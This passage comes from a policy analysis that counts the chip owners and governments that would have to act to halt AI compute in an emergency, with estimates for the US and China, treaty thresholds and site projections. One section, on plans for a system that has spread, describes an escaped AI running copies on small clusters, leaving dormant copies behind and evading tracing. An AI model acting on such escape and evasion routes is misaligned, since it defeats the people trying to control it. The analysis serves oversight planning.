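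China used powers like these after riots in Urumqi in July 2009, when the authorities quickly cut off most internet access across Xinjiang for about ten months. Three state carriers run most of China's internet backbone, so only a few organizations need to act to cut off a network. A cutoff could keep customers from reaching a model, and it might contain a system that was trying to spread. But a training run with its chips and data in one building could continue without an outside connection.

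The 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining is a closer comparison, because it aimed to shut down computing sites across the country. On May 21, a State Council committee called for action against mining. It took four weeks for that decision to become an order in Sichuan, where officials told power companies on June 18 to shut 26 suspected mining projects by June 20. The shutdown didn't last everywhere. By September, according to a Cambridge University estimate, China was back to about a fifth of the world's bitcoin mining, most of it presumably covert.

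### Is China close to one actor?

The argument for counting China as nearly one actor is that Beijing's decision would be final. Alibaba and Tencent are very unlikely to ask a court to block an emergency order from the State Council. In the formula above, the number of recipients that may refuse is therefore close to zero, which leaves one decision. American chip owners are more likely to sue, and their government has a weaker legal basis for the order.

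But about 38 organizations would have to carry out the order, including the five large private companies and about 33 state bodies. Reaching only the companies and the 13 most important state bodies would still take 18 calls. Without a common scheduler for the state's data centers, officials would have to pass the order down through ministries, provinces and cities, which took weeks in the 2021 campaign against bitcoin. They would presumably move faster in an AI emergency, especially if they had rehearsed, but there is no public example of China halting AI data centers.

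The Chinese government also has to know where the chips are, including the smuggled ones. It may already know about many of them, but an order to stop could give the owners of the rest a reason to hide them, and a few hundred chips in an ordinary server room might escape notice.

An order from Beijing would not directly bind the foreign companies that own most of the chips Chinese users rent abroad. An American order to Oracle might stop ByteDance's computing jobs in Malaysia faster than a Chinese order to ByteDance would.

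It is reasonable to count China as one actor in agreeing to a halt, but at least 38 actors there would have to carry it out. Halting compute in both countries would take at least two decisions, one in Washington and one in Beijing. Each government might wait for proof that the other had acted, and that wait could easily exceed the five hours Anthropic needed to comply.

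## How does the number grow if smaller clusters must stop too?

If a halt must also cover smaller clusters, the number of owners it must reach in the two countries grows from about ten to several thousand. About ten have a site large enough to train a frontier model. Perhaps 60 to 160 own at least 10,000 H100e, enough to serve a model to many users. Thousands own enough chips to run a single copy, which takes about 16. The first figure comes from counting known sites, and the other two are order-of-magnitude estimates.

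### How large a cluster a training run needs

The time a training run takes is roughly

time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilization),

where utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. The table assumes 50 percent utilization, which is optimistic. The larger run, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, is about the size of the biggest runs of 2025. The smaller one is the limit in a proposed treaty.

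| Cluster | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | 3 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 1.6 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 16 years |
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 1,000 years |

A month-long halt on frontier training could therefore leave a cluster of 10,000 H100s running, because the cluster would complete only about 5 percent of the larger run in that time. The halt would have to reach only the owners with at least 100,000 H100e at a single site, of which there are eight or nine in the United States and probably one in China. Weaker models can be trained on less, as Meituan did with about 17,000 H100e. If better methods cut the compute needed for training tenfold, clusters of 10,000 would matter as much as clusters of 100,000 do now.

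A developer could also split a run between sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together. Twenty of them would nominally match the computing power of one frontier-scale site, though slow links between them would slow the run somewhat. The warning mainly concerns states that secretly break an agreement. A halt of a few days leaves little time to set up such a run, but the ability to split runs between smaller clusters is a serious gap in a halt of several months.

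One proposed remedy is to slow the connections out of each group of, say, 128 chips. The group could still answer users' questions but couldn't exchange training updates with other groups fast enough to be useful. Small clusters could stay in use during a halt on training. But someone would need physical access to each cluster to change its network, so the planner would still have to reach the cluster's owner.

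### How many chips one copy of a model needs

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the main limit is memory. For the model's parameters (its internal numbers) alone,

chips for one copy = parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ memory per chip.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and servers usually hold eight of them. Meituan's model has 1.6 trillion parameters. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, it needs 1.6 terabytes of memory. That takes 20 H100s, so it needs three servers. Compressed to 4 bits, it would fit on two servers with room for working memory, though compression can make a model less accurate.

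Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish how large those models are. A model three times as large as Meituan's would need about 60 H100s at 8 bits, while one with 500 billion parameters would fit on a single server with eight H100s. So a copy of a current large model probably needs between 8 and 60 H100s. Nvidia's newer NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips that work as one machine, has 30 terabytes of fast memory and could hold several copies of Meituan's model.

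For a model that serves the public from many medium clusters, the useful minimum cluster size depends on the number of users. OpenAI used about 870,000 H100e to serve its customers at the end of 2025, which would fill 87 clusters of 10,000 H100e or 870 clusters of 1,000. Anyone trying to keep such a service running would look for the larger clusters first, so 10,000 H100e is a sensible cutoff, though not a physical limit.

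The number of owners matters only when the developer can't or won't stop the service, or when many companies serve the same open-weight model.

### Owners with at least 10,000 H100e

The best public list of medium clusters is out of date. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* describes this dataset, which was the basis for the study by Pilz and colleagues. Its compilers have since retired it in favor of the one on large data centers. To build it, they searched the web for terms such as "AI supercomputer", used a language model to extract cluster names, added machines from public rankings and rental marketplaces, and researched each one by hand. Its coverage in March 2025 was only 10 to 20 percent.

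In mid-2025 the dataset listed at least 13 American owners of existing clusters of at least 10,000 H100e. Seven are the five hyperscalers, SpaceXAI and CoreWeave. The other six include Tesla, Nvidia, the Energy Department and the AI startup Imbue. Some entries are doubtful. For example, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz may rent its chips, and Lambda's 32,000 may be spread across several clusters.

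The number of owners is probably lower than the 65 to 130 we would get by dividing 13 by the dataset's coverage. Large owners are the easiest to find, and much of what the dataset misses belongs to companies already on the list. Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs and almost none of the chips that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta designed for themselves.

Another estimate starts from Epoch AI's ownership data, in which owners grouped as "Other" held about 4.2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Excluding CoreWeave, they held 3.2 to 3.7 million, and American owners held perhaps half of that, or 1.7 million. There would be 34 of these American owners if they averaged 50,000 H100e each, or 85 if they averaged 20,000. Adding the seven largest gives about 40 to 90 American owners. Some of the 1.7 million belongs to owners below the cutoff, which would lower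 the count, but the stock has grown since the end of 2025, which would raise it.

The dataset lists seven existing systems in China of at least 10,000 H100e each, about 120,000 H100e in total. It labels only two of the seven as single clusters. Epoch AI conceals the names and rounds the numbers to one significant figure because Chinese sources had reportedly become less open after American think tanks used them. With the names concealed, the seven systems could have anywhere from one to seven owners.

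Adding estimates for each kind of owner gives a rough Chinese total of 20 to 70 owners. The five large private companies, the three state carriers, Meituan and, just barely, DeepSeek probably qualify. Other state bodies have very roughly 175,000 to 360,000 H100e. If the ten provincial-level regions with the most data centers hold half of that, they average 9,000 to 18,000 each, so most of the ten may qualify too, bringing the total to about 20. Holders of smuggled chips could add as many as 47 more if they averaged 10,000 chips each.

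Below 100,000 H100e, the halt must also reach actors outside the United States and China. About 11 percent of the computing power in the dataset is in other countries. Germany's Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Switzerland's federal institutes of technology and the cloud company NexGen, with a site in Norway, each had more than 10,000 H100e. Pilz and colleagues caution that a machine's location doesn't show who uses it, since customers elsewhere can use many of these machines through the cloud.

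### Owners of a single server

Nobody has counted the owners of 16 H100e. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, which a university department or a medium-sized company could afford.

One way to estimate the American number is to extrapolate from the counts at larger sizes. There are about 9 owners above 100,000 H100e and, taking a figure from the lower half of the range, 50 above 10,000. The number grows about 5.5-fold for each tenfold drop in the threshold. If that continued, there would be about 280 owners above 1,000 H100e, 1,500 above 100 and 6,000 above 16.

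This estimate implies that owners with between 16 and 10,000 H100e together hold about 1.2 million H100e, or 6 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which is high but possible. Starting from 90 owners instead of 50 would imply 5.8 million, more than the whole "Other" category, so the pattern can't be that steep. Starting from 40 gives about 2,600 owners above 16 H100e. This method can't give a more precise estimate than "several thousand."

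China has less compute in total, but it seems more scattered. If a tenth of its 1.8 million H100e belonged to owners with an average of 100 each, there would be 1,800 such owners. Both the tenth and the average are guesses.

| What the halt must stop | Smallest cluster that matters | Owners in the United States | Owners in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier training run | 100,000 H100e at one site | 8 or 9 | 1, possibly 0 or 2 |
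| A model served from medium clusters | 10,000 H100e | 40 to 90 | 20 to 70 |
| A model whose weights someone has copied | 8 to 60 H100s, taken here as 16 H100e | Several thousand | One or two thousand |

The last row has too many owners to telephone individually. If 100 officials each spent ten minutes per call, reaching all 6,000 owners would take ten hours, assuming that everyone answered and that someone had compiled the phone numbers beforehand. A government would probably have to broadcast an order, or cut off networks or power.

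### The thresholds in proposed treaties

Treaty proposals differ more than 3,000-fold on how small a cluster to regulate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that would cover any cluster above 16 H100e (*Summary*, 2026). The treaty would also monitor training runs above 10²² operations, and ban runs above 10²⁴ and further training of existing models above 10²³. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites a cluster threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is about 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision or 100,000 at 16-bit.

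The thresholds differ largely because they serve different purposes. The higher one would trigger scrutiny of frontier training. *Article V* of the draft treaty on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the lower one, 16 H100s. With that many chips, someone could reach the treaty's monitoring threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the ban. This limit would also exempt almost all hobbyists. According to the treaty's notes, enforcing it would be hard, and it might still have to drop to 8.

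*Article II* of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treaty defines an H100 equivalent by 16-bit speed, which differs slightly from the unit used here. The two measures agree for chips that, like the H100, run twice as fast at 8 bits. An older chip that gains nothing from lower precision counts for twice as much under the treaty.

Small clusters are also harder to find. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* rates data centers with 100,000 chips as easy to locate and those with 10,000 as probably easy. It rates those with 1,000 as uncertain and those with fewer than 100 as difficult. It estimates that finding even large sites could take days or weeks, which is too slow for an emergency unless governments have done the work in advance. Sales records, mandatory reporting and interviews with data center technicians could help with the search.

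It also suggests proceeding in stages, with owners of more than 100,000 H100e declaring and centralizing their chips within 10 days and owners of more than 10,000 doing so in the following 30 days, but this gives smaller owners time to hide chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes a staged start. An emergency halt could use the same order with shorter deadlines, perhaps hours for the first group and a day or two for the second.

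Any fixed threshold will become outdated as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel lower it when a model reaches a known level of ability with less computing than before. The limits in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) are expected to fall too. The treaty would also oblige states to build and test ways to quickly detect and halt dangerous AI development, which is closer to what an emergency requires.

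### Plans for a system that has spread

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts measures for containing an AI system into three classes. Class 0 measures stay within a single data center. Class 1 measures shut down particular clusters or cloud regions and cut network connections. Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity. They would probably harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, so he reserves them for when humanity is about to lose control permanently.

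His most useful claim for counting actors is that the number is likely to jump from one data center to many. An incident too big for one data center probably involves many copies or many cooperating systems, so he thinks a halt is unlikely to involve only two or three. If he is right, a planner should prepare to make either one call or a great many, and spend less effort on the cases in between. This is a judgment, since there are hardly any past incidents to learn from. The claim also applies better to a runaway system than to a halt on training, which could realistically involve about ten owners.

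Gruetzemacher also describes a short period after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers that people can identify and has no backups elsewhere. A few quick calls during that period could make thousands of later ones unnecessary.

For the period after the window closes, Barnett and colleagues list four kinds of emergency measure:

- tracing the system to particular machines, for instance through its internet addresses
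- slowing its spread, with strict identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and sites for online work
- last-resort shutdowns, such as cutting parts of the power grid, disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses or using cyber weapons
- automatic safeguards that keep failures from cascading through stock markets, power grids and supply chains

Identity checks at cloud companies seem the most practical of these, because they could deny the system access to thousands of small clusters without anyone having to shut them down. The checks wouldn't help if the system broke into servers instead of renting them. Tracing would shorten the call list most, but Barnett and colleagues warn that it could be effectively impossible. They also give monitoring of consumer computers their lowest grade for technological readiness.

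### Is reaching the largest owners enough?

The argument for halting only the largest owners is that they hold most of the capacity, so whatever keeps running can do less harm. Each additional call also stops less compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites in its dataset in September 2026 covered 44 percent of world AI compute. By early December the dataset had 13 more sites and covered 46 percent. The first 86 sites averaged about half a percentage point each, and the next 13 added about 0.15 points each. The comparison is rough because the older sites and the world total both grew in between.

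The argument is convincing for frontier training, because clusters below the threshold can't finish training a leading model in a useful time unless someone links them together. It is weaker for running a model with many users. Stopping 80 percent of the chips leaves 20 percent of the capacity, and the owners of the remaining chips could give that model priority over other work.

With copied weights, the remainder can be decisive. The number of copies that could still run is

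copies = (1 − coverage) × total compute ÷ compute per copy.

No realistic number of calls would reduce the number of copies that could still run to zero. The world has 20.2 million H100e, and each copy needs 16, so a halt that covered 80 percent of them would leave enough for about 250,000 copies. Covering 99 percent would leave enough for 12,600, and covering 99.99 percent would leave enough for 126.

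But a server with room for a copy won't necessarily run one. The system has to get into the server, stay unnoticed and have some way of doing damage. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step toward a catastrophe doesn't establish the whole path. A system confined to a few small clusters couldn't train a more powerful successor at today's frontier scale, since 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years. It might still run a damaging cyberattack.

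So the disagreement is about how many copies a system needs to do serious harm, and whether any have already left the developer's servers. If none have, it is enough to reach the developer and the owners of its chips. If some have, it still makes sense to call the largest owners first, because in the first hour they can shut down the most capacity that new copies could run on. This gives the planner time to trace the others.

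Restarting would also be slow. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system could leave dormant copies behind, and that lifting the restrictions before removing those copies would bring back the original problem. The thousands of small owners would each have to check their machines before switching them on again, and many would have no staff who know what to look for.

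## How fast is the number of actors changing?

Eight identified companies each own the chips at an American site of at least 100,000 H100e, up from three at the end of 2024. There will probably be nine or ten by the end of 2027. But the number of owners needed to cover a given share of the world's AI compute has not grown. The five hyperscalers' share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025, so the number needed to cover 70 percent fell from at least six to five. China has one owner above 100,000 H100e and will probably have two by January.

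### American owners above 100,000 H100e

The dates below come from Globaia's September 2026 copy of the site data, supplemented by a table that Epoch AI published in June. An owner joins the count when images or company statements suggest that enough of its site is running.

| Date | Identified owners | New since the previous row | Sites with an undisclosed owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 3 | Google (August), SpaceXAI (September), Meta (November) | 0 |
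| End of 2025 | 6 | Microsoft (March), Amazon (June), Oracle (September) | 2 |
| Mid-2026 | 7 | CoreWeave (February) | 3 |
| Early December 2026 | 8 | The owner at Lake Mariner (October) | 3 or 4 |
| End of 2027, projected | 9 or 10 | Perhaps Cipher (late December 2026), SoftBank (March 2027) | 6 |
| End of 2028, projected | 9 or 10 | None identified | 7 or 8 |

The undisclosed sites could push the current count above eight. Three of them are neighboring QTS campuses near Richmond, Virginia. The count stays at eight if a company already on the list owns the chips at all three, as Meta probably does at a QTS campus in Oregon. It rises to nine if one new company owns them all, and to 11 if three different new companies do.

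The first row is the least certain, and the true number of actors at the end of 2024 could be anything from one to four. SpaceXAI had exactly 100,000 chips at Colossus 1, and Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, had an estimated 100,556 H100e. Amazon is not on the list because it had only about 92,000 in New Albany, Ohio, and Meta's ownership in Oregon is only "likely".

The June table gives one, six and eight owners for the first three dates. It put Papillion at 80,000 H100e and omitted the Oregon site. It also treated Lake Mariner as a single Fluidstack site, while the September data divide it between two owners who were each below 100,000 H100e in mid-2026. So the June data show seven new owners in 18 months and the September data show four. The database covered 26 percent of world compute in March, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, and 44 percent in September, so comparing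 an old version with a new one would be even less reliable.

The number of owners is growing more slowly. Three joined the list in 2025 and two have joined so far in 2026. Cipher could be the third in late December, and only SoftBank is due to join in 2027. All five hyperscalers were on the list by September 2025, so none are left to add.

The flat projection for 2028 is probably too low. The database mostly covers sites where work has begun, and Epoch AI notes that the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. A company that starts building in early 2027 could be on the list by the end of 2028.

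### Planned sites in the United States

These are the sites behind the projections, with their status when Epoch AI last had images or news of them.

| Site | Listed owner | Status | Projected H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | Under construction; shell complete in July 2026 | 234,000 at the end of December 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Under construction; roof mostly on in July 2026 | 546,000 in March 2027 |
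| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | Announced at 1.2 GW; nothing running in March 2026 | — |
| QTS Eagle Mountain, Utah | Undisclosed | Under construction in May 2026 | 231,000 at the end of December 2026 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Undisclosed | Nothing running in May 2026 | 3.5 million in November 2027 |
| Vantage TX1, Texas | Undisclosed | One building running, with 39,000; a second planned | 155,000 in August 2027 |
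| STACK NVA02, Virginia | Undisclosed | One building running, with 61,000; five under construction | 251,000 in January 2028 |

Cipher may not be a new chip owner. Globaia lists it as the owner at Barber Lake, but Cipher has contracted to host Fluidstack there, and the chips will probably be Google TPUs for Anthropic. If the Lake Mariner owner also owns these chips, Barber Lake adds no new chip owner.

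Some of these dates will slip. In June, Epoch AI expected Amazon's campus in Madison County, Mississippi, to reach 510,000 H100e in September 2026, but its September data put the date at March 2028. Cedar Rapids was supposed to have 990,000 by mid-November, but it was not among the five largest sites later that month. Stargate Abilene reached a million in November, as expected. If Lordstown were delayed by several months, SoftBank would still be on the list by the end of 2027.

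### More owners on the list, but more concentration

An owner passes a threshold T when

s × f × W ≥ T,

where s is its share of world AI compute, f is the fraction of its chips at its largest site and W is the world total. The list can therefore grow just because W grows. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, which implies about 6.7 million H100e at the start of the year and 20.2 million at the end. An owner with a quarter of its chips at one site needed 6 percent of the world's compute to reach 100,000 H100e at the end of 2024. A year later it needed only 2 percent.

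If the stock triples again in 2026, as Epoch AI suggested in May, 0.7 percent will be enough. That seems possible, since Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship 23 million H100e this year, more than the world had bought by the end of 2025.

A company can join the list even while its share of the world's compute is shrinking. Suppose it had 1.2 percent at the end of 2024, all at one site. That is 80,000 H100e, which is below the threshold. If its share then fell to 0.9 percent by the end of 2025, it would have about 180,000 H100e, well over the threshold.

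The owners outside the five hyperscalers gained compute even as their share of the total fell. Even if they still held 37 percent at the end of 2024, that was only about 2.5 million H100e. A year later they held 29 percent, or 5.9 million H100e.

The true rise in the hyperscalers' share may be a little less than eight percentage points, because Epoch AI's records of Google's TPUs start in 2023. Adding older TPUs would raise Google's share more in early 2024, when the total was small, than at the end of 2025. The series also stops before SpaceXAI's expansion of Colossus 2 from about 280,000 H100e to 1,475,000, so the hyperscalers' share could have risen or fallen in 2026.

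### A threshold that rises with the largest site

In September 2024 a site with 100,000 H100e was close to the largest in the world. It is now about 7 percent of the size of Colossus 2. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled every seven months, so a threshold that kept pace would be

T = 100,000 × 2^(m/7),

where m is the number of months since September 2024. For early December 2026 this gives about 1.46 million H100e, very close to the 1,475,000 that Epoch AI lists at Colossus 2. Only SpaceXAI has a site that large.

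A cutoff at half the size of the largest site is more useful, because a company with a site that size could finish the same training run in about twice the time. The last column below shows the number of identified owners with sites that meet this cutoff.

| Date | Above 100,000 H100e | Above 500,000 H100e | At least half the size of the largest site |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 3 | 0 | 4 (cutoff 62,000) |
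| End of 2025 | 6 | 0 | 5 (cutoff 235,000) |
| Mid-2026 | 7 | 5 | 5 (cutoff 380,000) |
| Early December 2026 | 8 | 6 | 5 (cutoff 738,000) |
| Start of 2028, projected | 9 or 10 | 9 | 2 or 3 (cutoff 1.85 million) |

With the moving cutoff, the number of actors has hardly changed in two years. An undisclosed owner at Richmond would add one actor at each of the first two dates.

The companies on that list change, although their number stays at about five. Meta missed the cutoff at the end of 2025, when its largest site had 173,000 H100e, but passed it in January 2026 as Prometheus grew to 410,000. Google passed it at the end of 2025 but has missed it since. A planner using this cutoff would need to update the list every few months.

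The projected fall to two or three owners is doubtful. It assumes that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana reaches 3.7 million H100e on schedule. Amazon and Microsoft each have a site due to reach at least 1.5 million by March 2028, not far below the cutoff, and SpaceXAI could expand again. There could easily be four to six owners instead.

The moving threshold suits a halt meant to stop anyone from training the next record-breaking model, and under it the number of actors is stable at around five. The fixed threshold is better for a halt meant to stop models above a certain level of ability, because a 100,000 H100e site does not become less capable when someone else builds a bigger one. Better training methods would justify lowering the fixed threshold, and the number of owners would then grow faster than the table shows.

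The 500,000 column shows how quickly the number of companies above a fixed threshold can grow. No company had a site that large at the end of 2025, and six do now. CoreWeave, SoftBank and the owner at Lake Mariner are due to join them in 2027, although CoreWeave's site in Ellendale, North Dakota, would exceed the threshold by only 1 percent.

### What could change the American number

**Labs that buy chips.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in investing in their own compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026. In September, Epoch AI still described both as owning very little of the compute they use. If each acquired a large site, the number of owners would rise by two, but a combined list of owners and labs would not grow, because it already includes both companies as users.

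The labs' share of use may matter more than what they own. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI works through a case in which they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples. Their share after t years is then

20 percent × (4/3)^t,

which reaches 40 percent in mid-2028 and 50 percent in early 2029. At that point, two calls could stop half of the world's working AI chips. Epoch AI calls the illustration naive. The faster the two labs grow, the sooner their growth depends on how many chips the whole industry can make and pay for, and annual spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion.

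SpaceXAI now rents chips to Anthropic, Google and the coding-tool company Cursor. This adds users without changing the number of owners, and only Cursor is new to the contact list.

SoftBank would be a new owner, but OpenAI is the only listed user at SoftBank's Lordstown and Milam County sites and could stop its own jobs at both. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the two sites could reach 1.5 gigawatts within 18 months. Epoch AI inferred Lordstown's size by subtracting the 1.2 gigawatts later announced for Milam County from that total. If Milam County is built in stages, Lordstown's share of the 1.5 gigawatts could be larger.

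**Joint ventures.** Epoch AI assigns chips to the technology company involved even when a data center developer or outside investors own part of them. This applies to some of SpaceXAI's data centers and will apply to Hyperion. Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so such arrangements may become more common.

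Investors don't count as actors unless they control the chips, so most joint ventures probably don't change the number of actors. Joint ventures can still make it harder to find the right person to call. Globaia lists the owner of Anthropic's chips at Lake Mariner as "AI XPV Platform", with Google and the investment firm Blackstone as investors. A company set up to hold chips may have no operators of its own, so the call should then go to whoever runs the servers.

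**Mergers and failures.** A sale or failure of CoreWeave, which owes $46.9 billion, would affect this count more than that of any other neocloud. If a hyperscaler bought it, the number of owners above 100,000 H100e would fall from eight to seven. If it failed and its creditors sold its sites separately, the number could rise. Its site in Denton, Texas, has had about 253,000 H100e since July, and on current plans three more of its sites will be above 100,000 by the end of 2027, so selling those four sites to different buyers would turn one actor into four.

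A merger of two small neoclouds wouldn't add an owner to the count, because the threshold applies to a single site and their chips would still be in different places. An American company in bankruptcy often keeps operating under court supervision, so its chips might keep running and the same staff might answer the phone, though they might want a judge's approval before shutting down the company's main source of income.

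Some of the next large owners will be outside both countries. Nscale, a British neocloud, expects to have about 265,000 H100e in Narvik, Norway, at the end of 2026. In June, Epoch AI projected that G42's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates would reach 250,000 in December 2026 and 2 million at the start of 2028. A halt in only the United States and China would miss G42's site unless its user, OpenAI, agreed to stop.

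### China's planned sites

China's count is lower and is growing slowly. The table separates what is running from what is only planned.

| Site or plan | Built | Under construction | Announced or reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulanqab (owner perhaps ByteDance) | 123,000 H100e in four buildings | About 265,000 more in five buildings, due in the third quarter of 2027 | Three gigawatt-class clusters by 2036 |
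| Horinger (Huawei) | 81,000 H100e in three buildings | 23,000 more, due in late December 2026, and 37,000 in early 2028 | Up to 50 buildings, unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek's own site | None known | — | At least 160,000 Huawei chips |
| National computing network | Many separate centers | Links between them | Main infrastructure complete by 2029 |

Huawei should become the second Chinese owner above 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects Huawei's Horinger site to reach 104,000 around December 22. A local government announced a completion filing for the site's next building in September, and Epoch AI allowed three months to install the servers. The forecast is only 4,000 above the threshold, and estimates for this site have changed before. Globaia's September copy of the data had Horinger at 117,000 since July, which would already have put Huawei above 100,000.

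Ulanqab's expansion would not add an actor, since the same owner would presumably fill the new buildings. Epoch AI projects 388,000 H100e there in the third quarter of 2027, but that date looks optimistic. Its notes give late 2027 or early 2028 for all nine buildings, and the western buildings are taking about two years each, twice as long as the eastern ones.

Ulanqab's total might be lower too, because the projection appears to assume the same compute per megawatt as the chips there now. At Horinger, Epoch AI expects the building due in 2028 to use Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips and provide only about 270 H100e per megawatt, partly because it assumes some racks stay empty. At that density, Ulanqab would reach about 250,000 H100e.

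DeepSeek's planned minimum of 160,000 Ascend 950s would be about 80,000 H100e, since each chip has roughly half the computing power of an H100, according to Epoch AI. China would therefore have two owners above 100,000 H100e at the end of 2027, or three if DeepSeek exceeds its minimum and reaches around 200,000 chips. Private buyers whose sites nobody has found could add to that count.

None of these sites would come close to half the size of the world's largest. Ulanqab had about a third of the leading site's compute when its fourth building opened in December 2025, and it now has about 8 percent. Even if it reaches 388,000 H100e on schedule, it would be about a tenth of Hyperion's projected size at the start of 2028.

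A common scheduler for the national computing network could reduce the number of people who have to act, even if ownership stays the same. The 2029 date is only a target, and a scheduler built to distribute work would need extra permissions to stop that work.

### How chip controls affect the Chinese count

US export controls limit how many large sites China can fill. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output. Even if all of those chips went to large sites, they would fill only eight sites of 100,000 H100e. The three largest documented sites hold about 13 percent of the compute inside China. If large sites received the same share of new chips, Huawei's output would fill about one more site of 100,000 H100e a year.

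The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. About 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, and Epoch AI expects that supply to run out this year. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Output could rise sooner if more memory is smuggled in or Chinese memory makers expand faster.

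Export controls probably increase the number of small owners in China, because they push buyers toward smugglers. China could go several years with only two or three owners above 100,000 H100e while the number of small clusters that must be found for a wider halt keeps growing.
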